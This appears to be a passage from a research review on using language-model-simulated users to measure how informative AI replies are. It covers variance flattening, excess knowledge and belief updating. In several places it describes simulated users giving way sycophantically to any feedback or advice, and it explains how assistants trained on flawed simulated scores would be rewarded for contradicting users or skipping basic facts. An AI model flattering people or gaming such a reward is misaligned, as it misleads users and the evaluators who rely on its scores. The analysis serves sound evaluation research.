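There is stronger evidence that the later training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduces disagreement. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tracked Llama 3.1 70B through this training using the openly released Tulu 3 versions. The simulated people came from 12 countries in the World Values Survey, and each had a short persona describing their values and demographics. Before assistant training, the standard deviation of answers within a country was 1.22 times the human one, so the simulated people disagreed too much. After the first stage, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy in predicting individual answers rose by only 0.9 points. Two further stages left the ratio at 0.60.

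Jang and colleagues showed that assistant training also makes models worse at drawing random answers, but this can't account for the whole drop. Ziaei recorded the model's most probable answer rather than drawing one at random, so all the variety had to come from differences between the personas. For two models that Ziaei trained further on survey answers, drawing answers at random at temperature 1 barely increased the spread. Wang and colleagues tried higher temperatures with GPT-4, but its text became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

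Developers may accept the loss of variety because it comes with better responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured variety in tasks such as creative writing. Two assistants trained from the same base model produced the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct kinds of story, compared with 6.9 for the base model, but their stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's. Both assistants went through the same three training stages but lost variety at different ones, so no single stage is always responsible.

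*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that models that hadn't yet been trained as assistants gave more varied answers to survey questions, but many more of the answers were invalid, so using such a model isn't a simple solution. Safety training isn't the main cause of the low variation. When Ku and colleagues removed three models' tendency to refuse requests, the ratio of simulated to real standard deviation rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma.

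The way an evaluator asks the question also matters. Chen and colleagues compared asking each persona for a single answer with asking it for a probability for every possible answer. Asking for probabilities reduced the models' distance from the real American answers from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. But it did not correct the exaggerated influence of demographics. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median excess in $\eta^2$ went from 8 points to 10. A simulated population can therefore have a realistic overall spread of answers but too much difference between groups and too little within them. Asking for reasoning first may also be a mistake, since *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of simulated consumer choices, found that it made the distribution of answers less like the human one.

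### Best guesses vary less than people

Even a perfect predictor would flatten beliefs to some extent. Suppose an evaluator knows only whether each person in the made-up population has a degree and wants the smallest possible average squared error. The best guess for each person is their group's average, which is 60% for graduates and 40% for everyone else. These guesses have a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 32 for the real beliefs. Better reasoning could not improve the guesses, but they lose all the variance within each group.

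In their Taiwanese election study, Ku and colleagues conclude that the loss of variance is partly a property of the prediction task. The regression on demographic facts kept only 38% of the real standard deviation, while the random forest kept 72% and the three language models kept 67% to 85%. On whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament, the random forest kept just 20%, less than any of the language models.

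This comparison is only a partial defence of language models. Their prompts included the share of the population that gave each answer, so they had help producing a realistic spread. Also, prediction from limited information explains only the loss of variance within groups. In the made-up example, the best guesses preserve the real 20-point gap between graduates and others, so a simulation that doubles the gap must have some other problem.

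Choosing simulators only by how many individual answers they get right tends to favor those that understate disagreement. The most accurate model in Ziaei's tests, which had been trained on other survey answers, was right 57.9% of the time. Its answers had half the standard deviation of the human ones, but only 11% in Nigeria, or about 1% of the variance. Giving everyone in a country that country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, while removing all disagreement within each country.

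Training on human answers doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models on answers from three large surveys. With more than about 3,000 answers, the typical chance that two answers to the same question would match came within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. With fewer answers, one model became less realistic at first. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found a smaller benefit. After training on an earlier round of the same survey, a model could rank questions by how much people disagreed on them, but it still understated the amount. Differences in training and measurement may explain some of the conflict with Ziaei's results. Together, these studies suggest that language models can represent disagreement, but that neither assistant training nor optimizing for accuracy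 on individual people encourages it.

### What a flattened prior does to a score

On Pew's question about trade between the United States and China, 98% of the digital twins but only 42% of real adults said that China benefits more. Another 24% of real adults said that both countries benefit equally, compared with at most 2% of the twins. Suppose one assistant tells users that China benefits more, and another tells them that both benefit equally. The table shows how the two replies score if an evaluator treats each share as a typical user's prior. In the last two rows, each reply is assumed to multiply the reader's odds by nine.

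| | "China benefits more", real prior | "China benefits more", simulated prior | "Both benefit equally", real prior | "Both benefit equally", simulated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 42% | 98% | 24% | 2% |
| Surprisal | 1.25 bits | 0.03 bits | 2.06 bits | 5.64 bits |
| KL divergence | 0.62 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.80 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Absolute belief change | 45 points | 2 points | 50 points | 14 points |

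The simulated prior makes surprisal too low for the first reply and too high for the second. The first reply looks like something people already knew, although more than half of them had not given that answer. About a quarter of people already agreed with the second reply, but the simulated prior makes it look like news to almost everyone. The twins' answers put the simulated share who agreed with it at no more than 2%, so its simulated surprisal is at least 5.64 bits. Leaving out the 19% of real adults who were unsure would not remove these errors, because the real surprisals would then be 0.95 and 1.75 bits.

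KL divergence and belief change are too low for both replies, because a simulated user who is almost certain can't become much more certain and needs much stronger evidence to become less certain. All three scores also exaggerate the second reply's lead. By KL divergence, the second reply scores about 1.3 times as high as the first against the real prior, but about 15 times as high against the simulated one. None of the three scores depends on which reply is true, so a developer who trained an assistant on them would reward it for contradicting whatever the simulated users agreed on.

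The problem is worst for answers that no simulated person gives. Among real adults, 21% said that "stands up for what he believes in" describes Trump "not at all well", so a reply asserting this has a surprisal of 2.25 bits. None of the twins chose that answer, which makes its surprisal infinite. Adding 1 to each count, as *AutoDiscovery* does, would keep the surprisal finite but make it depend on the number of simulated people. It would be 6.7 bits with 100 people and 12.3 bits with 5,000.

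When a simulation exaggerates the differences between groups, it distorts comparisons between audiences. In the made-up population, the claim about antibiotics has an average surprisal of 1.92 bits for people without a degree and 0.94 for graduates. In the simulation, the figures are 1.82 and 0.53. An evaluator using the simulation would conclude that graduates had much less to learn from the reply than they did, because it leaves out the graduates who thought the claim only 30% likely.

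## Do simulated users know only what real users know?

On factual questions, simulated users often agree with one another because most of them give the correct answer. Pew Research Center's three surveys included 13 questions testing factual knowledge. Real adults answered about half of them correctly on average, and their digital twins about 80%. Pew's prompt had explained that a realistic respondent would not know about some topics and would sometimes get facts wrong. The table shows the share who chose the correct answer on eight of the questions.

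| Correct answer | Real adults | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| The First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press | 52% | 98% |
| NATO's members are mainly in Europe and North America | 58% | 98% |
| NATO focuses on protecting its members' security | 56% | 99% |
| Ukraine is not a member of NATO | 46% | 76% |
| European NATO members have increased their defence spending | 34% | 56% |
| Greenland is a territory of Denmark | 63% | 82% |
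| The First Amendment protects opinions expressed by influencers | 65% | 70% |
| The Constitution does not protect the press from private companies | 33% | 30% |

The twins did better than adults on 12 of the 13 questions. On six of them, at least 98% of the twins were right, while adults scored no higher than 75% on any of the 13.

The exception was the question about private companies, and even there the two groups may have differed. Twins who did not answer correctly almost always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong answer. If that held for this question, about 70% of the twins were unsure. The adults who missed it probably included many who believed that the Constitution protects the press from companies.

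### Why ignorance is hard to simulate

When a model plays someone who has never learned a fact, the model itself has usually learned it. The persona changes only the prompt, so the fact can still affect the model's answer, though it couldn't affect the person's. To answer realistically, the model would have to estimate how likely this person is to know the fact, and what they would believe if they didn't. The model's training makes this harder. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers train mainstream models to be broadly capable and to correct themselves. It proposes giving each simulated student an *epistemic boundary*, an explicit statement of what the student can draw on and which misconceptions they hold.

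Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, found an early case of excess knowledge, which they called a "hyper-accuracy distortion". They had OpenAI's models answer ten general-knowledge questions as 1,500 imaginary people, who had to make their best guess without looking anything up. In an earlier study, 52 real people had answered five of the same questions. Their median guess for the melting point of aluminium was 240°C, and the middle half of their guesses spanned 532 degrees. The middle half of the guesses from both ChatGPT and GPT-4 were all 660°C, the correct answer.

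The original GPT-3, which had no assistant training, gave a median of 435°C and an even wider spread than people. Aher and colleagues therefore suspected that training assistants to be more truthful had made the later models' simulated answers too accurate. Results from successive versions of GPT-3 fit this explanation, but OpenAI had not released their training details. The prompts also gave only a title and a surname, so the models had no information about what Ms. Huang knew. Pew's twins had far richer profiles but still showed more knowledge than the people they simulated.

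Some of the excess may instead come from models always giving a persona's most likely answer. Such a model would get the press-freedom question right every time, even if it correctly estimated that 52% of adults know the answer. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often behaves this way. But this can't explain all of Aher and colleagues' results. When asked how many Earth days a year on Mars lasts, the real people had a median guess of 365, the length of Earth's year. A model that only repeated the typical human guess would also have answered 365, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had a median of 687, which is correct.

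### What excess knowledge does to the score

Suppose an assistant tells users that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press. If an evaluator treats each share in Pew's results as a typical user's prior, the reply has a surprisal of 0.94 bits with the human prior and 0.03 bits with the simulated one. About half of the readers would learn something from the reply, but an evaluator using the simulated prior would score it as confirming what they already knew.

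The gain in accuracy has the same problem. A simulated reader who starts 98% sure of a fact has a squared error of 0.0004, so even a perfect explanation can't improve accuracy by more than that, compared with up to 0.23 for a human reader who starts at 52%. The simulated prior also makes misinformation look less harmful. If a false reply divides the reader's odds of believing the fact by nine, accuracy falls by 0.57 from the human prior but by 0.02 from the simulated one, because the simulated reader is still 84% sure of the truth.

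Simulated users' excess knowledge can also reverse the ranking of two replies. With the human priors, a reply stating the press-freedom fact has a higher surprisal (0.94 bits) than one stating that the First Amendment protects influencers' opinions (0.62 bits). With the simulated priors, the reply about influencers has the higher surprisal, at 0.51 bits, about 18 times that of the reply about the press. Training an assistant on the simulated scores would teach it to skip basic facts that many users don't know.

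Excess knowledge is a greater problem for factual replies than errors of opinion are for replies about politics. Pew's twins overstated support for some opinions and understated it for others, so some of the error would cancel out in a score averaged over many opinions. Nearly all of their factual errors favoured the truth, so averaging over more questions would not remove the bias. Across the 13 facts, the average surprisal is 0.93 bits with the human priors and 0.42 with the simulated ones. Excess knowledge also reduces the measured gain in accuracy, which an evaluator can calculate only for factual claims.

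### Readers who are unsure or wrong

On opinion questions that offered "not sure" as an answer, people chose it 16% of the time and the twins 4%. When Pew Research Center asked whether the United States should send ground troops to Venezuela, 17% of adults were not sure, but none of the twins were, with either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. Because every twin already had a view, the simulation couldn't show how a reply that set out the arguments might have helped those adults form one.

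For factual questions, the simulation also lacks people who believe something false. In the example below, the shares of people who know the fact follow Pew's averages, and the other numbers are made up. Everyone reads a correct reply that multiplies their odds on the correct answer by nine.

| Reader | Prior to posterior | Gain in accuracy | Share of real group | Share of simulated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
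| Knows the fact | 95% to 99% | 0.002 | 50% | 80% |
| Is unsure | 50% to 90% | 0.24 | 30% | 20% |
| Believes the opposite | 10% to 50% | 0.56 | 20% | 0% |

The average gain is 0.19 in the real group and 0.05 in the simulated one. Nearly all of the real gain goes to people who are unsure or wrong, whom the simulation leaves out. People who are wrong may not trust a reply that contradicts them. The unsure readers would then benefit most, and a simulation that treated them as already knowing the fact would hide most of the reply's value.

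The twins understated both how many people had heard a lot about data centers and how many had heard nothing. When Pew Research Center asked adults how much they had heard, 25% said "a lot", 49% "a little" and 26% "nothing at all". Among the twins, 94% said "a little" and 3% gave each of the other answers. This looks more like the twins' habit of choosing middle answers than a lack of knowledge, since the question asked people to describe their familiarity and did not test it.

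### Personas that deny knowing

A simulated user may deny knowing something that still affects its answers. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told personas that they had never heard of an obscure item, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. They then asked each of two models 96 questions about whether the persona knew the item, and no persona claimed to.

In a separate experiment, the personas received the same statement and rated real items and invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb", on a scale from 1 to 7. A persona that used no knowledge of the real items should rate both kinds about the same. But across five models from OpenAI and Google, real items with favourable facts on record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts.

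Real items with unfavourable facts on record scored higher or lower than invented ones depending on the subject. Real household chemicals scored 0.57 points lower on a scale about hazards, while real brands scored 0.63 points higher on a scale about buying, perhaps because they seemed familiar. Averaged over all the unfavourable items, the difference was only 0.08 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so pooling them would have hidden both effects.

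The study had no human comparison. Real people who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer its name to "Psyllyer humb", so some of the difference may not come from stored knowledge. The personas did affect the scores. In a version without the statement about the specific item, expert personas gave the favourable items an average of 5.51, while personas with little knowledge of the subject gave the same items 3.89 and the invented counterparts of those items 3.37.

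An evaluator could adapt this method to simulated priors by pairing a true claim about a real drug with the same claim about an invented one. If a simulated user who has supposedly heard of neither drug gives the claim about the real drug a much higher probability, the model's own knowledge may be affecting the prior. Specifying in the persona what the user doesn't know is harder at scale, because the evaluator must first know which users lack which facts.

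### Limiting what a simulated user can use

Researchers who simulate students have tried to reproduce ignorance more directly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes earlier research in which naming a school grade in the prompt changed models' answers, but the answers did not reliably match those of real students.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken in grades 4 to 6. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. Six models, told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes, got between 95.6% and 98.5% right. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newest models tested, scored highest. Random guessing got 37.8% right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

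The researchers then limited how much of the text the model could use. The model read the text and wrote down at most four facts, and the program removed the text before giving the model the questions. This reduced the gap between the simulated and real average scores from 28.7 percentage points to 12.9 for GPT-5.4, and from 27.9 to 3.7 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The limited models still didn't make their errors on the same questions as the pupils. Question difficulty correlated at 0.90 between two separate groups of pupils, but at 0.30 between the limited Llama model and the pupils. A variant that chose two facts for each question raised this to 0.46, but left a gap of 23.8 points between its average score and the pupils'. Flipping correct answers at random could also match the pupils' average score, but the correlation was then near zero. An evaluator who needs a prior for a particular fact needs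 a simulated user that gets the same questions wrong as real users, so matching their average score isn't enough.

This method is also harder to apply to prior beliefs. The answers to a reading test are in the text, so Balog and Bakken could remove them from the prompt. But the fact that antibiotics do nothing for a cold comes from the model's training data, so deleting text from the prompt won't remove it.

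A simulated user also needs misconceptions, and must keep them until a reply gives a reason to drop them. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this with maths mistakes, such as adding two fractions by adding their top numbers and their bottom numbers. Seven models played students who had given a wrong answer. They then received feedback about the mistake that led to it, feedback about a different mistake, or just a statement that the answer was wrong. A student with a real misconception should benefit mainly from the first kind.

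The simulated students corrected themselves almost regardless of the feedback. On one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model, gpt-oss 120B, reached the correct answer 96% of the time after relevant feedback, 94% after irrelevant feedback and 93% after the bare statement. Do and colleagues subtract the average of the last two rates from the first to get a *Selective Flip Score*, which would be 1 for a perfectly selective student. No model scored above 0.14, even when the prompt encouraged it to consider whether the feedback was relevant. The models that best solved the problems without guidance scored lowest.

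Fine-tuning helped much more than prompting. After training on examples of selective responses, a small Qwen model's score rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a second set of questions, while a small Llama model's score rose by 0.447 and 0.09. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, following the researchers' rule for how a student should respond. No real students took part, so the study shows that training made the models more selective, but not how selective real students are. The models also had to infer the misconception, because the prompt gave them only the wrong answer.

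The same fault would distort an informativeness score. If the simulated neighbour gave up his belief about antibiotics at any hint that it was wrong, a reply that only said it was wrong would score about as well as one that explained the difference between viruses and bacteria.

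## Do simulated users change their minds as real people do?

An informativeness score also depends on the posterior, which is the user's belief after reading the reply. Even if a simulated user starts with the right belief, the score will be wrong if the simulated user reacts to the reply differently than a person would. Do and colleagues had no human students to compare with their simulated ones, but other researchers have compared how simulated users and real people change their minds, in some cases person by person.

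### How people move after an AI reply

Wu and colleagues provide a benchmark for human readers by recording people's beliefs before and after an AI reply. Each participant rated 24 claims, half factual and half opinions from a Reddit debate forum, and the researchers sorted the responses into five categories.

| Category | What the participant did | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Crossed to the AI's side after it disagreed | 21.0% |
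| Reinforcement | Became surer after the AI agreed | 28.7% |
| Weakening | Kept their stance but became less sure after the AI disagreed | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | Gave the same rating again | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

The AI disagreed with the participant's first stance in about 43% of trials, and in nearly half of those the participant switched to its side. On average, participants moved 15.4 points towards the AI's position on factual claims and 10.9 points on opinions. They also moved further when they had started out unsure.

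People misread which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of trials. They moved away from its actual position in 75% of those trials, compared with 13% of the others. A language model playing the reader would probably misread fewer replies, so a simulation may understate how often an unclear reply moves people away from the AI's position.

These shares depend on the task. The AI was always right about the factual claims. No group rated the claims twice without reading a reply, so some small changes in the ratings may be noise. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* describes an experiment on visual judgements in which people reversed their choice in only 30% of the trials where an adviser contradicted them, and did so more often when their first choice had been wrong. Because people's readiness to change varies, a fair test gives simulated users and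 people the same material.

### Simulating each participant's change of mind

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, ran such a test with 391 people in the United Kingdom. The participants rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A random half saw each statement in a negated form. For each topic, all participants then read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Some received two comments in favour and one against, some the reverse, and some a more neutral set.

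The researchers then had six language models simulate each participant. Each model received the same statement and comments, and the person's initial stance, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and answers to a short personality test. It then predicted the person's final stance and their ranking of the comments. Because each simulation started from the person's real initial stance, any error in the predicted final stance was an error in predicting how that stance changed.

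The table compares the simulated final stances with the real ones across 1,173 changes of mind (391 people, three topics each). The average difference is the real stance minus the simulated one. The mean absolute error is how many steps on the scale the predictions were off by on average, regardless of direction.

| Model | Average difference | p-value | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
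| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.058 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.90 |

Pohl and colleagues found a systematic directional bias only in Llama. GPT-5 Mini had the average difference closest to zero, but its individual errors were the second largest.

### Why the average can be right when individuals are wrong

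To test for bias, Pohl and colleagues averaged the differences between the real and simulated stances. They then repeatedly flipped the signs of those differences at random and counted how often the new average was at least as far from zero as the original. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If a model put half the people one step too high and the other half one step too low, the average difference would be zero and the test would find no bias, even though every prediction was wrong.

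The threshold also made the test easier to pass. Because they tested six models, the researchers divided the usual 5% threshold by six, so a model failed only if its p-value was below about 0.8%. This correction guards against false claims of a difference, but in this test finding no difference counted as a pass. GPT-5.2 would have failed at 5%. When the researchers split the data by topic and by set of comments, they also found differences that had cancelled out in the overall average.

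For scoring replies, individual errors are a larger problem than bias. Even Llama's bias was only an eighth of a step, while the models' typical errors were between 0.64 and 0.90 of a step. The main results don't compare the models with a simulator that always repeats the person's initial stance, which would help show how bad these errors are. That simulator's mean absolute error would equal the average distance people moved.

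Within a model family, larger models usually had smaller individual errors. In a further test of the Gemma 4 family, the error fell steadily with size, to 0.69 for the 31-billion-parameter model. Size did not predict directional bias, and training a model as an assistant had no consistent effect on accuracy. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent successes could come from memory, because the Reddit comments, and perhaps people's reactions to them, may have been in the models' training data.

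### Small changes made too often

After reading the comments, simulated people changed their stance more often than real people did, but each change tended to be smaller. Overall, the simulated people moved slightly further on average, and the amount they moved varied less from one to the next.

The simulated final stances also differed significantly in distribution from the human ones for all six models, and most models gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. Variance flattening therefore affects final stances even when the initial beliefs come from real people.

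Other studies also found that simulated people change their minds too readily. According to Pohl and colleagues, *ChatGPT is a people pleaser* (Rieger and Roesler, 2026) had language models give an estimate, read advice and revise the estimate. The models moved towards the advice far more readily than people did and rarely kept their first answer.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested whether simulated people respond to social influence as real people do. They used 12 openly available models to build digital twins of 341 people from demographic and personality data. In the original experiment, people rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. Each person did this three times, giving 1,023 cases to simulate. The twins changed their ratings more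 than the people did, and their changes were only weakly correlated with those of the people they represented.

To measure conformity, the researchers compared each change with the gap between the person and their peers. If $r_0$ is the first rating, $r_1$ the revised one and $\bar r$ the peers' average, they calculated the rank correlation between

$$\bar r-r_0 \quad\text{and}\quad r_1-r_0.$$

A high correlation means that those whose ratings were furthest below their peers' tended to raise them the most, and those whose ratings were furthest above tended to lower them the most. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for every model except a small Qwen model, whose changes were unrelated to its peers' ratings. The difference from people was statistically significant for eight of the other 11 models, and the highest correlation was 0.55, for a small Llama model.

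Some of this apparent conformity may come from the measure. Both quantities subtract $r_0$, so random error in the first rating makes them rise and fall together. Suppose a model gives 0 by chance when it would usually give 2, and then returns to 2. If its peers average 2, it seems to have followed them, even if their ratings had no effect on it. The twins also started from their own simulated ratings, which often differed from those of the people they represented. Pohl and colleagues' study used real starting points and still found that models changed their answers too often.

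The prompt may encourage change too. Proma and colleagues' instructions asked the twin for a short rationale "explaining your update", which implies there should be one. Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions may tend to act on any option the prompt mentions, though they did not test this. An evaluator could reduce the pressure to change by stating in the prompt that many people keep their rating.

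A model may also give too much weight to disagreement. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that when a model could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much. This is only a possible explanation, because the model was not simulating a person and the simulated users in the other studies could see their starting belief. If simulated users share the tendency, replies that contradict them will score too high compared with replies that support them.

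### What prompts the change

A simulated user might also move by the right amount for the wrong reasons. Pohl and colleagues checked this with the comment rankings. Each pair of rankings scored 1 if the person and the model ranked the three comments in the same order and −1 if the orders were opposite. The average for each model was between −0.04 and 0.02, so the models' rankings were essentially unrelated to people's.

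People disagreed about which comments were convincing, so one person's order might have been hard to predict even with a good simulator. That partly excuses this result, but the models also failed to reproduce the disagreement, since they ranked the comments in much the same order whichever persona they were given.

Advice that people call convincing may not change their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser or a human one, or received no advice. They judged the AI more convincing than the human, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. An evaluator should therefore ask a simulated user for its belief again after the reply, instead of asking how persuasive the reply was.

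The wording of the statement influenced some models more than it influenced people. Among the simulated people played by Gemini, those who saw the statement that everyone should receive a basic income lowered their support for it by 0.54 points on average, while those who saw the opposite statement lowered their support by only 0.05. Real participants lowered theirs by similar amounts with either wording (0.43 and 0.36). Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same kind of difference on this topic. An evaluator can check for the problem by testing the simulated user with both wordings of each claim.

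Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. The researchers removed them from the personas for three models but kept the initial stance and familiarity with the topic. Qwen's average difference rose from 0.055 to 0.083 without demographics, but was 0.073 with both kinds of detail removed. GPT-5 Mini's stayed close to zero with both removed, and Llama's stayed between 0.11 and 0.13 throughout. These averages don't rule out an improvement in individual predictions, but the human data give little reason to expect one. Apart from one difference between part-time and full-time workers, these details did not predict how people's stances changed. The initial stance, the topic and familiarity with it were better predictors.

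### When the starting belief is simulated too

An evaluator who uses a simulated prior has no real initial stance to give the model. Pohl and colleagues tested this situation by having each model predict participants' initial stances from their familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality. All six models failed to reproduce the distribution of stances, and again gave too few extreme answers. When the models then read the comments and updated from these predicted stances, the final stances of all six were systematically biased.

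The test compared final stances, so a simulated person who started one step too low and then moved by the right amount would still end one step too low. This second failure therefore doesn't show that the changes were worse. But the wrong starting point would still distort several scores unless the evaluator replaced it with a real person's.

Proma and colleagues' models did not reproduce people's initial beliefs either. The distance between the simulated and real distributions ranged from 0.28 to 1.40 rating points, compared with 0.06 between two random halves of the human sample. The twins' first ratings correlated at best 0.31 with those of the people they represented. Models that reason before answering gave the statements an average rating of 1.45, while people gave them about 2.25 and the other models 2.55. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that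 the reasoning models may have recognized which ones, which would be another case of simulated users knowing more than the people they represent.

Errors could also accumulate over a conversation, because the belief after one message becomes the starting point for the next. Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift". They tested only one step, so they don't know how fast the errors would grow. A score such as deceptive regret, which adds up the changes in belief after every message, would include the unnecessary ones.

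### How the errors affect a score

Simulated users who change their minds too easily make weak replies look informative. In a made-up example, real and simulated readers start out giving a true claim a 20% chance of being true. One assistant simply asserts the claim, and another explains why it is true. The assertion moves one in ten real readers to 60%, the explanation moves half of real readers to 80%, and the rest stay at 20%. Every simulated reader moves, to 35% after the assertion and to 50% after the explanation.

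| Average score | Assertion, real readers | Assertion, simulated readers | Explanation, real readers | Explanation, simulated readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute belief change | 4 points | 15 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| KL divergence | 0.06 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The simulation ranks the two replies correctly but makes them look much more alike than they are. The assertion's gain in accuracy is 16% of the explanation's with real readers and 56% with simulated readers. An assistant trained on the simulated score would therefore get more than half the explanation's reward for giving only the assertion.

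The explanation's scores are wrong even though the simulated users' average belief change matches that of real people. Large changes contribute disproportionately to KL divergence, so that score falls when many small changes replace a few large ones. The gain in accuracy rises, because the first steps towards the truth reduce the squared error more than the last ones do.

The pull towards neutral can add a false signal even when a reply has no effect on people. Suppose a simulated nurse starts 98% sure that antibiotics do nothing for a cold and drifts to 90% after reading a reply about something else. The KL divergence is 0.12 bits, more than 20 times the divergence when she moved from 98% to 99% after the true reply about antibiotics. The gain in accuracy would at least be slightly negative, at −0.01. A trial run with an irrelevant reply would reveal both this drift and random noise.

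## Do evaluations with simulated users reach the same verdict as evaluations with people?

An evaluation can reach the right verdict even when its simulated users' beliefs differ from people's. Evaluators often only want to know which of several assistants is best, and an error that lowers every assistant's score by the same amount does not change the ranking. If simulated users already know half of what every assistant tells them, all the assistants will look less informative than they are, but the best one may still come first. Errors that affect some replies more than others can change the ranking. For example, the excess knowledge of Pew's digital twins was uneven enough to reverse the order of two replies about the First Amendment.

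Some researchers have run whole evaluations with both people and simulated users and compared the results, because tests of individual beliefs can't show which kind of error will dominate.

### Rating tutors and writing assistants

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of simulated users. In the study, 107 paid participants worked with nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, such as an email or story. After each of the 909 conversations, the participant rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants, and GPT-4o, prompted separately, rated those conversations on the same scale.

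GPT-4o, when given a simple prompt, wrote messages averaging about 90 words in the maths task, compared with 16 for people. The researchers then added a profile of each user, which could describe what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote and how they interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. In tutoring, a profile of the person's interaction style raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77. In document writing, the full profile raised it from 0.55 to 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with $5.33 for a human conversation about maths and $6.50 for one about a document.

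These correlations compare 27 group averages, one per assistant for each of three difficulty levels or three document types. The same simulations match people's ratings much better or worse when the ratings are averaged at other levels of detail.

| Ratings compared | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 group averages | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Overall averages of the nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

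In tutoring, the simulated users ranked the nine assistants well. The profiles did not improve that ranking, since the prompt without them had reached 0.97. In document writing, the ranking was poor, but people had rated most of the assistants almost equally, with seven of the nine averaging between 8.45 and 8.82. An ordinary correlation, which accounts for the distances between scores, was 0.93, probably because both people and simulated users rated one assistant, Phi-3 Medium, far below the rest. The simulated users could identify an assistant that almost everyone disliked, but they were little help in choosing among the good ones.

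The profiles also gave the simulation an advantage that most evaluators wouldn't have. GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the person's real conversation, so the simulated user was partly re-enacting that conversation. An evaluator simulating new users has no conversations to extract profiles from.

The simulated users didn't cause all of the disagreement. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its group averages correlated with people's at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in document writing, so part of the gap came from the rating step. People also disagreed with each other. Among 34 pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, 56% gave ratings more than a point apart, so even a very good simulator would struggle to predict the rating of a single conversation.

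### What a rank correlation of 0.7 permits

A rank correlation compares two orderings and ignores the distances between scores. If $n$ assistants have no tied scores, and $d$ is the difference between an assistant's two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In the made-up example below, the rank correlation between the two columns is exactly 0.7.

| Assistant | Gain in accuracy, real readers | Gain in accuracy, simulated readers |
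|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 (1st) | 0.11 (2nd) |
| B | 0.20 (2nd) | 0.10 (3rd) |
| C | 0.18 (3rd) | 0.12 (1st) |
| D | 0.05 (4th) | 0.09 (4th) |
| E | −0.04 (5th) | 0.08 (5th) |

The simulation puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order. An evaluator could use it to drop D and E and then test the other three with people. But an evaluator who relied on the simulation alone would pick C, which teaches people just over half as much as A.

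The sizes of the simulated gains are even less reliable than their order. Real readers learn six times as much from A as from D, while the simulated gains differ by about a fifth. Assistant E leaves real readers worse informed but has a positive score in the simulation. Correcting the order of the first three assistants would raise the rank correlation to 1 without fixing either problem. An evaluator needs accurate gains to decide whether a better assistant is worth its extra cost, or whether an assistant misleads people.

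If scores from simulated users and scores from people both follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.7 means that about one pair of assistants in four is in the wrong order. Most of these mistakes involve assistants with similar scores, as is usually the case when developers compare a new version of an assistant with the previous one.

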